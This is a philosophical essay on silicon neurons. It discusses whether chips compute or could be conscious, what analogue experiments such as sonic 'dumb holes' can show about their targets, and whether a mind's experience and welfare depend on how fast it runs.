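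In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Lerchner against the broader view that computation is a property of physical mechanisms. They argue that someone still has to choose what counts as a state, where the system ends, and how its states correspond to a computation. Stricter rules narrow these choices but don't remove them. Bishop and Nasuto add that two different machines running the same computation share an abstract type, and an observer has to decide which machines belong to that type.

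This argument would wrongly imply that mass depends on an observer, since two one-kilogram stones also share something abstract. A biologist describing metabolism also has to choose which molecules and reactions to include, yet Bishop and Nasuto consider metabolism a real feature of organisms. They have a better answer to the metabolism objection, because a living cell makes and maintains its own boundary, and hunger matters to an animal without any outside interpreter. A silicon neuron's designer sets its boundary, and nothing in the circuit works to maintain it.

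That is a real difference, but it supports the claim that consciousness requires metabolism more than the claim that computation is only a description. As evidence, they cite a small robot controlled by a culture of rat neurons, which showed no sign of agency or understanding. They conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. The result only weakly supports that conclusion, because such a small culture might show no understanding even if metabolism were irrelevant.

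### Enbrainment and dedicated hardware

Chalmers's requirement of separate regions is close to what Shiller calls enbrainment, the degree to which dedicated hardware carries out each major part of an algorithm. A system is highly enbrained if the same component plays the same role from moment to moment, doesn't switch between very different roles, and serves only that system. A Bitcoin-mining chip with its own circuit for each step of SHA-256 is highly enbrained. RANDOM.ORG, a service that makes random numbers from atmospheric noise, also has dedicated equipment, but many unrelated systems share it.

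Shiller considers human brains fairly enbrained, though neuroscientists disagree about how specialised their parts are. An ordinary computer is not enbrained, because its processor works on one task after another and a variable may move between memory locations while a program runs.

Enbrainment could help block trivial mappings. To find a brain's algorithm in a wall, an interpreter has to gather scattered molecular states into odd groups and change which molecules stand for which part over time. The interpreter can't do this if each part needs its own lasting component and the components must affect one another as the algorithm requires. Shiller presents enbrainment only as a possible contribution to solving the problem.

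Requiring separate regions would be too strict as a condition on all computing, because it would exclude laptops, which are plainly computers. Chalmers held back from fully endorsing the requirement because it might exclude systems that most people would say compute. It is more plausible as a condition on minds, but it would then need a justification other than excluding walls. It also wouldn't satisfy Searle, who had already granted that a tighter definition could exclude walls.

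The benefit comes from dedicated hardware, whether analog or digital. The Bitcoin chip is digital, and so are Shiller's main neuromorphic examples, Loihi, SpiNNaker and IBM's TrueNorth. Their processors store settings in local memory and exchange short messages, so each processor mostly keeps the same role. How enbrained these chips are depends on how finely one divides the algorithm. Each of Loihi's cores may be dedicated to its own group of neurons, but the roughly one thousand neurons in a group share the core's circuits. A digital chip with a separate circuit for every neuron would be more enbrained than Loihi.

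Analog chips may also lack circuits dedicated to a single neuron or system. Neurogrid's neurons share synapse circuits with their neighbours. BrainScaleS-2 is a shared facility, so the same circuit can represent part of a bee's brain in one experiment and help to play Pong in another.

Still, analog designs make enbrainment more likely, because every neuron needs its own capacitor. Digital designers can let neurons share circuits, which often makes better use of expensive hardware. Shiller therefore expects data centres to keep using general-purpose processors that serve many users at once. He expects dedicated neuromorphic hardware to do better in robots, which need fast responses and have limited power.

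## What experiments on a physical model can show about its target

Many researchers use silicon neurons to study living ones, and they can do so whether or not the chips could have minds. But an experiment on a chip measures silicon, so its result is evidence about brains only if there is good reason to think it holds for brains too. Philosophers of physics have argued about this kind of inference for black holes, which nobody can experiment on. They use the term "analogue simulation" for studying an inaccessible system through a different physical system described by the same equations.

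### Black holes for sound

In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off heat radiation. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, it would be about a hundred million times colder than the microwaves that fill space. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (Thébault, 2016) compares detecting this radiation to seeing the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb.

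The calculation also has a weak point, called the trans-Planckian problem. Gravity stretches light that climbs away from a black hole, so the radiation must have started with a much shorter wavelength. Near the hole's edge, that wavelength is so short that physicists expect their current theories to fail.

In 1981 the physicist William Unruh showed that sound in a moving fluid behaves in a similar way. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, no sound from beyond that point can travel back upstream. The point where the flow reaches the speed of sound is a horizon, like the edge of a black hole. The equations for light and sound have the same form, except that one contains the first of these expressions where the other contains the second:

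light near a black hole: c² − 2GM/r

sound in a moving fluid: c² − v²

In the first expression, c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and r is the distance from its centre. In the second, c is the speed of sound and v is the speed of the flow. Both expressions are zero at the horizon. Unruh inferred that Hawking's derivation should also work for sound, so the fluid's horizon should emit phonons, the smallest units of sound. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole because sound cannot escape from it.

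The match holds only under certain conditions. *The latest frontier in analogue gravity* (Field, 2021) lists several, including that the fluid has no viscosity and doesn't swirl, and argues that experiments rarely if ever meet them all. The fluid's equations also fail for waves shorter than the distance between atoms, which resembles the trans-Planckian problem. If a dumb hole radiates anyway, the radiation can survive at least one breakdown of the equations that predict it.

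Steinhauer (2015, published in a journal in 2016), in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement*, reported Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum fluid. One laser held rubidium atoms in a thin line, and another created a sharp drop in energy that moved along the line. Relative to the drop, the atoms on one side flowed at 0.24 mm per second, slower than the speed of sound there (0.57 mm per second), so sound could escape upstream. On the other side, they flowed at 1.02 mm per second, faster than the speed of sound there (0.25 mm per second), so the flow carried all sound away from the horizon.

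Hawking radiation should come in pairs of particles, with one escaping the black hole and the other falling in. Nobody can observe the particle inside a black hole, but Steinhauer could photograph both sides of the dumb hole's horizon. If two phonons left the horizon 20 ms ago, one should now be about 7 micrometres outside and the other about 15 micrometres inside. Small variations in the gas's density at such pairs of points should therefore be correlated. Steinhauer found these correlations by combining 4,600 runs. If phonons of different frequencies are independent, the correlations between high-energy pairs were too strong for classical waves to produce, so those pairs were entangled.

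*Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016) challenged the result. In a reply, *Response to version 2 of the note concerning the observation* (2016), Steinhauer put the evidence for entanglement at 5.7 standard deviations. Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature*, then tested the predicted temperature,

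T = (ħ/2πk) × d(v − c)/dx

where x is the distance along the flow, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Their measurements of the flow gave 0.35 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, which means that v − c rose by about 0.29 mm per second for each micrometre at the horizon. Over 7,400 runs, the correlations fitted a thermal spectrum at that temperature, with no adjustable numbers. This is strong support for Unruh's prediction about fluids, though Steinhauer was on this team too, so it was not an independent replication.

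Other groups have looked for the effect in different systems, including light pulses in optical fibres and a chain of ten superconducting quantum bits (*Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking Radiation*, 2026). But *Analogue Hawking radiation in nonlinear quantum optics* (2026) notes that in nearly all the optical experiments, researchers sent in a wave and watched the horizon convert it. A black hole's radiation would have to arise without an incoming wave, as it did in Steinhauer's condensate.

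### Whether a fluid can be evidence about black holes

Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2014) argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that experiments on dumb holes could confirm that real black holes radiate. Their argument requires one model that fits the laboratory system, another that fits the target, and a match between the terms of the two models. Experimenters then observe the effect in the laboratory and infer its counterpart in the target.

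A model of black holes can share its equations with a fluid and still be wrong about black holes, so the argument adds a universality premise, that the radiation doesn't depend on what a system is made of at the smallest scale. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed in 2005 that this is true under certain conditions, for instance if the shortest waves start in their lowest-energy state. Finding the effect in several materials would further support the premise. Thébault holds that Steinhauer's experiment can't confirm anything about black holes without the premise, and recommends being sceptical for now even of the argument that includes it.

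Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, frame the argument in probabilities. Suppose universality has a 50% chance of being true, and Hawking's model has a 90% chance of fitting black holes if it is true and 10% if it is false. The model then starts with a 50% chance of fitting black holes. If a laboratory experiment is 1.9 times as likely to succeed when universality is true than when it is false, one success raises the model's probability to 62%, and four successes in different materials raise it to 84%. Further successes cannot raise it above 90%, because the model could still be wrong even if universality were certain. If the truth of universality had no bearing on whether the model fits black holes, the experiments would leave the model's probability at 50%.

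Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that the original argument assumes its conclusion. Hawking's radiation follows from his model, so anyone who assumes that the model fits black holes has already assumed that they radiate. In their view, laboratory work can confirm only that anything the model accurately describes will radiate, not that the model accurately describes black holes. They think the probabilistic version has the same fault in a weaker form, because it assumes that universality bears on black holes. If the argument worked without that assumption, physicists could become ever more confident about black holes without observing one.

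The probabilistic version assumes only that black holes might belong with the fluids, but the size of its result depends on figures that experiments on fluids can't provide. If the 90% and 10% were 51% and 49%, laboratory work could raise the model's probability by at most one percentage point.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, think the objection would also rule out inferences we accept. Galileo inferred that the Moon had mountains from shadows that looked like those on Earth, but he had to assume that light travels in straight lines there too, which nobody had confirmed. *Beyond the limits of analogue experiments* reports that some defenders of dumb-hole experiments equate the circularity worry with general scepticism about induction. Galileo's case shows that evidence can be useful even when it depends on an untested assumption, but there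 is more reason to doubt Hawking's model at short wavelengths than there was to doubt that light travels in straight lines on the Moon.

Nappo and Cangiotti also reject the appeal to universality. In an earlier version of their paper, *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022), they point out that Unruh and Schützhold's result holds only under certain conditions, and that nobody knows whether black holes meet them. Field's *Putting theory in its place* (2021) reports a similar doubt, that universality arguments for Hawking radiation look weak compared with those that explain why different materials share certain behaviour.

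Their alternative is the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of material analogy, which is how a drug's effect on mice can be evidence about people. The two systems must have similarities that scientists can recognise without first accepting the disputed theory. Those similarities must be relevant to the predicted effect, and no known difference can undermine the inference. Black holes and dumb holes both have a stable horizon and a maximum speed for waves, and in both, unknown or different physics takes over at short wavelengths. These similarities don't depend on Hawking's model. On Hesse's account, radiation from a dumb hole is a modest reason to think that short-wavelength physics won't prevent radiation from a black hole.

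This is the most plausible of the three positions, partly because it is the smallest claim. Nappo and Cangiotti accept that only something like direct observation could strongly confirm Hawking radiation.

### From a chip to the cortex

Neuroscientists can measure the target of their models, while black-hole physicists cannot. Crowther and colleagues give the example of a pendulum and an electrical circuit that resonate according to the same equation. We can learn about pendulums from the circuit because anyone can check that pendulums follow the equation. Crowther and colleagues accept that physical models and computer simulations can both provide confirmation when researchers can test them against their targets.

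Suppose researchers emulate a patch of cortex with AdEx neurons on BrainScaleS-2. When they weaken the inhibitory synapses, the whole network begins to fire in bursts 400 µs apart, or 400 ms in biological time. When they turn off adaptation, the bursts stop. The researchers suspect that each burst builds up the adaptation current, which silences the neurons until it fades, and that real cortex would do the same.

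The researchers first have to make sure that the chip itself isn't causing the bursts. A few neurons with unusual transistors might be triggering them, or crowded communication lines might be losing spikes when the network is most active. To check, the researchers can assign the model's neurons to different circuits, repeat the run on another chip, and count the lost spikes.

Researchers also need evidence that the model fits the cortex. They can inject currents into living cells, adjust the model to match the recordings, and then test it with currents they didn't use for the adjustment. The model's connections must match the cortex too, because the bursts also depend on their number and strength. If the researchers shrank the network to fit the chip, they must check that this didn't create the bursts.

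The best evidence would come from making the same changes in living tissue. Bursts about 400 ms apart after a drug weakens inhibition would support the model, but synapses that temporarily run out of transmitter could cause a similar rhythm. Blocking the adaptation current with a drug is a better test, because the bursts should stop if the model is right and continue if transmitter depletion causes them.

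Suppose, for illustration, that cortex has a 90% chance of bursting if the model fits it and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the model has a 30% chance of fitting, the overall chance of bursting is 41%. If recordings of cells raise the chance of a good fit to 80%, the overall chance of bursting rises to 76%. Running the network on ten more chips would make the researchers surer of what the model predicts, but not of whether it fits the cortex.

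Dardashti and colleagues prove a related result for dumb holes. Under their assumptions, the more confident physicists already are in the laboratory model, the less they learn about the target from a successful experiment. They conclude that physicists would learn more from materials they understand less well. Nappo and Cangiotti reply that experimenters need to understand a material to interpret what happens in it. Both points apply to silicon neurons. Results from a well-understood chip are easier to trust, but the fact that the chip follows the AdEx equations gives no new reason to think that cells follow them.

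If a numerical simulation produced the same bursts, it would support the same prediction about the cortex, and researchers would need the same recordings and drug tests to test it. The simulation has no crowded lines or mismatched transistors, but it could have rounding errors or too long a time step. Because the two methods have different sources of error, seeing the bursts in both is better evidence that the equations produce them than seeing them twice in either one.

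The chip has the practical advantages that it can run many biological hours quickly and that its neurons differ from one another without anyone planning it. On Neurogrid, these differences produced a gradual response that the designers had not built in. A programmer can also add random differences to a simulation and control their size, so the chip's variation is useful mainly because it can reveal effects nobody thought to include. But transistors don't vary in the same way as cells, so researchers would still have to measure how much real neurons vary.

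The physical likeness between chip and cell adds little in this case. The voltages in both rise and fall, but the simulation can reproduce them accurately enough to predict the bursts. The likeness would matter if the bursts depended on a feature that the chip and the cell share but the equations leave out. On Hesse's account, the researchers would then have to show that this feature was relevant.

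Chips can also be useful without being evidence about cortex. Field argues that dumb-hole experiments can be used to detect a more general form of Hawking radiation and explore which physical conditions produce it. Similarly, a chip could show which kinds of networks burst when their inhibition weakens, and neuroscientists could then look for those conditions in the brain.

### Why experience is harder to test

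Researchers can draw conclusions about the cortex from a chip's bursts because the bursts consist of spikes, which the model describes and researchers can record in both systems. This reasoning does not extend to conscious experience, which the model does not describe and researchers cannot record in both systems.

| What the argument needs | Hawking radiation | Bursts in the cortex | Conscious experience |
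|---|---|---|---|
| A model that fits the laboratory system | Yes, well-tested theory | Yes, after calibration | Only for voltages and spikes |
| A model that fits the target | Unconfirmed for black holes | Researchers can test it on cells | Only for voltages and spikes |
| Matching terms for the effect | Phonons and light | Spikes and spikes | None |
| Observation in the laboratory system | Correlations in density | Recorded spikes | No detector |

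Dardashti and colleagues explain that matching equations guarantee a term in the target's model that corresponds to what experimenters observe in the laboratory. Without such a term, they say, the laboratory system isn't simulating the target's behaviour. The AdEx equations have terms for voltage, adaptation and input current, but none for pain or for seeing red. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich objected that physicists can't assume that Hawking's model fits black holes. Even if the AdEx model fitted neurons perfectly, it wouldn't support conclusions about experience, because nothing about experience follows from its equations.

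The argument also fails because nobody can detect experience in a chip. Steinhauer could photograph the gas and look for correlations, but here there is no observation of experience to carry over from the chip to the brain. The argument could instead run from brains to chips, since people know that they themselves are conscious. The chip would then be the inaccessible target, and anyone making the argument would have to assume that it is like a brain in the relevant respect.

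A theory that linked experience to something measurable could give researchers something to look for on a chip. Suppose it held that people are conscious whenever activity in one part of the cortex spreads widely enough to others. Researchers could test this by recording brain activity in people who are awake, asleep or under anaesthesia and comparing it with those people's reports of their experience. They could then measure how widely activity spreads on a chip. If it spread widely enough, the chip would meet the theory's condition, but that wouldn't show that meeting the condition is enough for consciousness in silicon.

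Reports can help show which patterns of firing matter, but they are unlikely to settle whether the firing has to happen in living cells, for the same reason they couldn't settle Chalmers's switching experiment.

A universality premise, that the material doesn't matter, might fill this gap. Chalmers's neuron-replacement argument could give theoretical support for it, much as Unruh and Schützhold's result does for Hawking radiation. But physicists can look for Hawking radiation in several materials, whereas every uncontroversial case of consciousness involves a living brain.

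Crowther and colleagues use consciousness as an example of this problem. A functionalist might give a 75% chance to the claim that any system with the right functional design is conscious, while a dualist, who thinks the mind is something over and above the physical, might give it 1%. Observing thousands of conscious humans shouldn't persuade the dualist that the population of China as a whole is conscious. The probabilities support their conclusion, because both views predict that humans are conscious, so observing more of them shouldn't change either person's estimate.

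Material analogy might still offer some support. People often cite it as a reason to think other animals are conscious, since they share ancestors, brain structures and behaviour with us. Common ancestry makes it likely that they also share features with us that nobody has examined. A silicon neuron resembles a living one because engineers copied certain features, which gives little reason to expect the features they didn't copy. The chip has changing membrane voltages, which a numerical simulation lacks, so it would be more likely than the simulation to have experiences if those voltages turned out to matter.

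## Whether a mind would survive being speeded up or slowed down

If a network on BrainScaleS-2 had experiences, it would have them about a thousand times faster than a brain does. Eighty years of life would take about 29 days. If the person it was talking to paused for 200 ms before answering, which is normal in conversation, the wait would last 200 seconds on the network's time scale. No existing chip comes close to holding a mind, but the question of speed applies to minds in any material, including living tissue. Would a mind survive being speeded up or slowed down, and if it did, how much would it experience in each second of clock time?

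### What uniform rescaling preserves

The equation for a leaky membrane stays the same at any speed if time is measured in units of the membrane's own time constant. The argument that a mind would survive a change of speed extends this to the whole mind. If every process in a brain, its body and their surroundings sped up by the same factor, each event would still have the same causes and effects, events would happen in the same order, and the ratios between durations would stay the same.

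The argument then needs the philosophical premise that causal relations and ratios of durations determine whether there is a mind, whose it is and what it experiences. If that premise is true, the speeded-up mind is the same mind as the original.

Functionalists will probably accept that premise, since Chalmers's description of a system's functional organisation doesn't include its speed. Someone who thinks that only living cells can have experiences could accept a narrower version, that the same cells would have the same experiences if they worked faster. Speed is therefore a separate issue from material, even if a chip can't have experiences because it lacks the right chemistry.

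*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis posted online, argues that experience has to keep pace with the brain's functions. If a spell slowed every process in a listener's brain but the listener's experience kept its old pace, the experience would get ahead of the processing, and the listener would experience a conversation before having it. This is a good argument that experience cannot run ahead of the brain, but it doesn't rule out that experience would stop if the brain ran below a certain speed.

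Fever suggests that a mind doesn't depend on the exact speed of its ion channels. If human channels respond to warmth as strongly as Hodgkin and Huxley assumed for the squid's, a fever of two degrees speeds them up by about a quarter, yet people with such fevers usually stay conscious and remain themselves. The change is small, however, and it isn't uniform, because warmth affects different processes by different amounts.

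A test of whether a mind survives being speeded up or slowed down must change the brain's speed relative to a clock beside it. Relativistic time dilation does not do this. A traveller moving at 99.5% of the speed of light ages one year while ten pass on Earth, and nobody doubts that the traveller's mind survives. But the traveller's clock slows by the same factor, so each thought takes its usual time by that clock.

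### Speeding up only part of the system

If a person's brain sped up by a factor of 1,000 and nothing else did, reaching for a cup would still take about half a second. That is more than eight minutes on the brain's time scale, so the person would probably feel paralysed.

A sped-up brain connected directly to ordinary eyes and ears would produce different spikes, not just the same spikes sooner. Inputs arriving 1 ms apart would no longer add together, because the effect of the first would fade to almost nothing before the second arrived. The brain would need converters to repackage the signals, or simulated surroundings that ran as fast as it did, like those of the virtual bee.

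A brain that was speeded up while its inputs arrived at their usual speed could still have a mind. But the argument that a mind would survive being speeded up assumes that its inputs speed up too, so it wouldn't show that this mind was unchanged. Waiting so long for inputs would be much like being in solitary confinement, and months of solitary confinement change people.

Speeding up the neurons but not learning would do a different kind of damage. Suppose a new memory needs an hour of chemical changes to become permanent. If the neurons run 1,000 times faster and the chemistry doesn't, the person will do nearly six weeks' worth of thinking before the memory becomes permanent. The first few seconds of thought might be the same, but the person would soon remember and forget different things.

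Some physical effects also don't speed up with the neurons. If a brain kept its voltages and capacitances but did everything 1,000 times faster, its currents would be 1,000 times larger, and its power would rise from about 17 watts to 17 kilowatts. Heat wouldn't leave the tissue any more easily, so the brain would overheat. A chip can largely avoid this with smaller capacitors, which need less current. But if a chip running 1,000 times faster than a brain takes a second to warm up, that second is about 17 minutes of the network's time, so the chip's temperature follows its activity differently from a brain's.

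Changing currents also induce electric fields, whose strength depends on how fast the currents change. In the fast brain, currents 1,000 times larger would change 1,000 times faster, so the induced fields would be a million times stronger while the membrane voltages stayed the same. These fields are negligible in an ordinary brain, and a chip's designers can keep them small by using short wires. They would matter if they altered the neurons' firing, and they might also matter to the few theorists who identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field.

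Speeding up a brain doesn't change the speed of light. Light takes half a nanosecond to cross 15 centimetres. In a brain of that size running 1,000 times faster than normal, this delay is equivalent to half a microsecond at normal speed, which is harmless, but at a billion times faster it is equivalent to half a second. No one can rescale all of physics, so the argument that a mind would survive a change of speed has to assume that the mind depends only on processes an engineer can rescale together.

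### Whether experience depends on milliseconds

Human experience has characteristic durations. Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Herzog and colleagues in which people watched a stream of vertical lines with small sideways offsets. Two opposite offsets cancelled out in what people saw if they came within 450 ms of each other. When three offsets came at 0, 330 and 490 ms, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were closer together. This suggests that the brain updates conscious vision in separate windows of about 450 ms.

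If the brain and the display both ran 1,000 times faster, the window should shrink to 0.45 ms and the same offsets should cancel. The experiment can't show whether experience would survive, because all the participants' brains ran at about the same speed. In another study that Mogensen cites, researchers used weak alternating currents to speed up or slow down the alpha rhythm, normally 8 to 12 cycles per second, relative to the rest of the brain. This changed people's judgements of how long a stimulus lasted. The result fits the view that ratios matter, though it concerns judgements and not whether experience exists.

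Christopher Peacocke proposed the example of Speeded-Up Earth, a planet where everything happens twice as fast as here, and used it to argue that experience represents absolute durations. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, holds that Oscar on Earth and Fast Oscar on Speeded-Up Earth have identical experiences of duration, and Chalmers has expressed sympathy with this view. Phillips thinks we perceive durations only in relation to one another and to our own stream of thought.

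The main evidence comes from people who thought they were about to die. In one set of interviews, 78% said that time had seemed to pass differently, nearly always more slowly, and 68% said that their thoughts had speeded up. Phillips argues that if they had perceived the world as slower in absolute terms, it would be hard to explain why they didn't report thinking at their usual speed. On this view, they perceived a mismatch between the speed of their thoughts and the speed of the world, and could describe it either way. This is a plausible account of the reports, but these people's thoughts speeded up while the world didn't, whereas on Speeded-Up Earth there is no mismatch to notice. Phillips also concedes that a gradual speeding up, with no break in consciousness, needs more careful thought.

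In a few theories, physics helps determine how long a conscious moment takes. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that such moments occur when quantum states inside neurons collapse, after a time set by Planck's constant and the gravitational energy involved. If they were right, speeding up the spikes wouldn't by itself speed up experience. But their theory would also rule out consciousness in silicon neurons at any speed, because the circuits lack the quantum process. For theories based on spikes and synapses, the millisecond timing of human neurons doesn't seem to be a requirement for having a mind.

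### Clock time and subjective time

Even if a mind survives a change of speed, it may be unclear how much good or bad it experiences. If a mind running about 1,000 times faster than normal is in pain for one second by the clock, it could be said to have suffered for one second or for about 17 minutes.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that where the duration of an experience matters morally, it is the subjective duration that matters. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes their example of an uploaded mind running 1,000 times faster than the original brain. The upload can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails in the time a dropped coffee mug takes to fall. A prison sentence of four calendar years would last 4,000 subjective years for the upload, while a sentence of four subjective years would end in about 35 hours.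 Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish this from drug-induced distortions of time, in which thoughts race but the brain's basic computations probably run at much the same speed.

If the principle is right, one mind running 1,000 times faster could have as much happiness or suffering in a year as 1,000 ordinary people. Mogensen says that Carl Shulman and Bostrom rely on the same intuition when they argue that digital minds could have superhuman capacities for welfare and account for most of the wellbeing in the future.

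Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, gives a case that makes the principle attractive. Someone must choose between two hour-long sessions of equally intense pain. Just before one of them, the person's neural processing will double in speed, which will make the hour feel like two. The commonsense choice is the session at normal speed.

But Lee denies that stretches of experience have a felt length of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* explains that some philosophers think an experience of change must itself unfold in time, while others think a single moment of consciousness can present a whole sequence of events. Lee takes the second view. On this account, an hour of pain is a series of such moments, and only a single moment can present something as long or short. A person may later look back on the hour and find that it seemed long, but that impression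 is not a feature of the pain.

In Lee's example, two people, Quickly and Slowly, experience time at different rates, and each has five minutes of constant pain. Their pains are equally intense at every moment, so nothing in the pains themselves makes one worse. By the same reasoning, five minutes and fifteen minutes of constant pain in one ordinary person don't differ in how they feel, because each moment of the shorter pain has an exact match in the longer one. Lee calls this result paradoxical but accepts it, and suggests that we may have to rethink how we measure pain. The argument therefore counts against measuring pain by clock time as well as by subjective time.

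### Mogensen's case against felt duration

Mogensen also doubts that subjective duration matters, but keeps the ordinary view that a pain is worse the longer it lasts by the clock. The disputed claim is that, of two pains with the same intensity and clock duration, the one that feels longer is worse for the person who has it.

Someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it must be felt duration, meaning how long an experience feels rather than how long the person believes it lasted. Felt duration is hard to identify in a fast mind, because the mind's normal speed would feel neither fast nor slow to it. Mogensen therefore looks at what changes when people feel time slow down, and asks whether that would make a pain worse.

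One candidate is the speed of thought. Phillips and the philosopher Valtteri Arstila defend the theory that an event feels long when an unusual amount of thinking, imagining and remembering goes on during it. Mogensen finds this plausible but replies that faster thinking during a toothache doesn't in itself make the toothache worse. It might make the pain more intense, for instance if the person began to imagine disasters, but the harm would then come from the intensity. Amounts of thought are also hard to compare between very different minds.

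Simon Prosser's related theory is that felt duration depends on the actions a person perceives as possible in a given time. Mogensen thinks the same objections apply, since having time to catch a falling mug doesn't make a headache worse.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* replies that it matters which thoughts change speed. If only someone's musings speed up, the person has racing thoughts, but if the processes that take in the world speed up too, the world seems to move in slow motion. The thesis suggests that in the second case the thoughts that make up the person have changed speed, as well as the thoughts the person is having.

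That distinction is vague, but it exposes a gap in Mogensen's argument. When someone with a toothache has racing thoughts, only the thoughts are faster than normal. In a uniformly speeded-up brain, the activity that produces the pain speeds up too. Someone can agree that racing thoughts don't make a toothache worse and still think that 1,000 times as much pain-producing activity would.

### Counting frames

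The other theory Mogensen considers does apply to the pain itself. Karl Ernst von Baer suggested in the nineteenth century that experience is a succession of separate frames, like a film, and that we measure time by their rate. In Carla Merino-Rajme's modern version, an event feels longer if the experience of it contains more frames. If each frame of pain counts equally, a mind with 1,000 times as many frames per second suffers 1,000 times as much per second.

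Mogensen objects that a mind could be continuous, with no frames to count. Treating each of its waking periods as a single experience would imply that eight hours of unbroken pain are no worse for it than one second. So the number of frames can't be the basic measure of pain, and something else must explain why that number matters.

One possible explanation is that more frames reveal more detail. Suppose that the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity. A pain with an intensity of 8 in one moment and 2 in the next has a total badness of 64 + 4 = 68. A slower mind that averaged the two moments would feel an intensity of 5 in both, for a total of 25 + 25 = 50. But this explanation depends on a guess about how the brain averages pain, and averaging makes no difference to a pain of constant intensity.

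The other explanation supposes that there are gaps between frames, in which the person is briefly unconscious without noticing. If each burst of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, pain fills x/(x + y) of the time. Packing the bursts together can at most remove the gaps, which makes the pain worse by a factor of

1 + y/x

If a pain comes in bursts of 20 ms separated by gaps of 30 ms, filling the gaps could make it at most 2.5 times worse. For a pain to become 1,000 times worse this way, it would normally have to fill only a thousandth of the time it seems to fill. Mogensen adds that even this wouldn't support the view that felt duration matters, because the pain would be worse only by filling more clock time.

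On this explanation, speeding up a mind uniformly does not increase its pain per second. The bursts shrink to 20 µs and the gaps to 30 µs, so pain still fills 40% of each second. *The Subject in Subjective Time* reports one way around this. If frames have no length, any number of them can fit into a second, and one could add them up. But this means counting frames again, which brings back the problem of continuous minds.

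Frame rate is also a doubtful guide to how time feels. Lee points out that hearing distinguishes much shorter intervals than vision does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. This weakens inferences from the speed of animals' senses to how they experience time. According to Mogensen, a pied flycatcher can see a light flicker at up to 146 flashes per second, compared with about 60 for a person. The bird's faster vision is poor evidence that a minute of pain feels more than twice as long to it.

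### Simone's life at different speeds

Many people think subjective time must matter because they consider cases in which a whole life is replayed. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record all of Simone's neural activity from birth to death, down to the molecules. Engineers later use the recordings to run digital simulations of her life. Suppose each simulation is conscious and has exactly Simone's experiences. Some runs last for decades and others less than an hour. An 80-year life simulated in one hour runs about 700,000 times faster than the original.

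Each life feels the same from the inside, so each seems to contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. Since the runs take very different amounts of clock time, clock time can't be what matters. Mogensen agrees that this would follow if the lives contained equal amounts, but rejects that premise and answers the two arguments for it.

According to the first argument, Simone and her copies couldn't tell their experiences apart, and experiences that nobody could tell apart are equally good or bad. Mogensen asks which moments we should compare. If we compare the lives ten minutes after each began, Simone is a newborn and the fastest copy is in her teens, so their experiences are easy to tell apart. If we match moments by subjective time, we have assumed that subjective time is the right measure.

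One experience can seem worse than another even when their moments can be paired so that no pair can be told apart. This is a problem for a defender who treats any such pairing as enough to make two experiences indistinguishable. For example, one mind might exist for one second, in constant pain and with almost no memory, while another exists for two seconds in the same pain. If each moment t of the first is paired with moment 2t of the second, every pair matches, but the two-second pain still seems worse.

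The second argument is that a run carries out the same computation at any speed. A Turing machine is defined by its sequence of states, not by how long each one lasts, so if the mind is such a computation, clock time can't matter to it. Mogensen replies that the model omits time, and that this doesn't show time is irrelevant to minds. Critics have long complained about this omission, and defenders answer by adding information about how long the brain takes for each step. Experience happens in time too, so a model without time is presumably incomplete.

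Both rebuttals succeed against the arguments as stated, but a defender of equal lives can repair the first argument by pairing physical events instead of moments. Suppose the brain processes behind the constant pain include 50 spikes per second. The one-second pain then involves 50 spikes and the two-second pain 100, so they can't be paired one to one. But every spike in Simone's brain has exactly one counterpart in each simulation, whatever its speed. This standard doesn't depend on how long anything feels, and it still implies that the two-second pain is worse. It assumes that pain depends on the amount of activity and not on clock time, which Mogensen could deny.

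Measuring a pain by the amount of activity in it, rather than by clock time, works less well for a pain that involves no activity. If a pain could consist of a constant voltage, a faster circuit would have no activity to speed up during it, and clock time would seem the better measure. Living brains probably contain no such pains, since their neurons keep firing, but an engineer could hold a circuit's voltage constant.

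The computational argument can be repaired in a similar way, without assuming that the mind is a computation. Suppose two identical brains go through the same physical events, but everything in one happens twice as fast, so that signals travel at twice the speed and the gaps between spikes are half as long. It is hard to see what the slower brain has more of, apart from time. Mogensen could answer that this extra time is the relevant difference, and that any description of experience, computational or not, omits something real if it leaves out time. But a complete description can include the extra time without implying that it makes the pain worse.

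In the 2012 discussion that followed Tomasik's post, Pablo Stafforini suggested that speed changes only the density of experience, not its quantity. Tomasik agreed, adding that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however fast a machine runs them. The steps to count would have to be events in the modelled brain, such as spikes, rather than steps of the processor. A simulation with time steps of 0.01 ms takes ten times as many as one with steps of 0.1 ms, but it would be strange if Simone suffered ten times as much because her programmer wanted more accuracy. An analog circuit has no such steps to count. Nobody knows how to compare spikes or similar events between minds with different designs.

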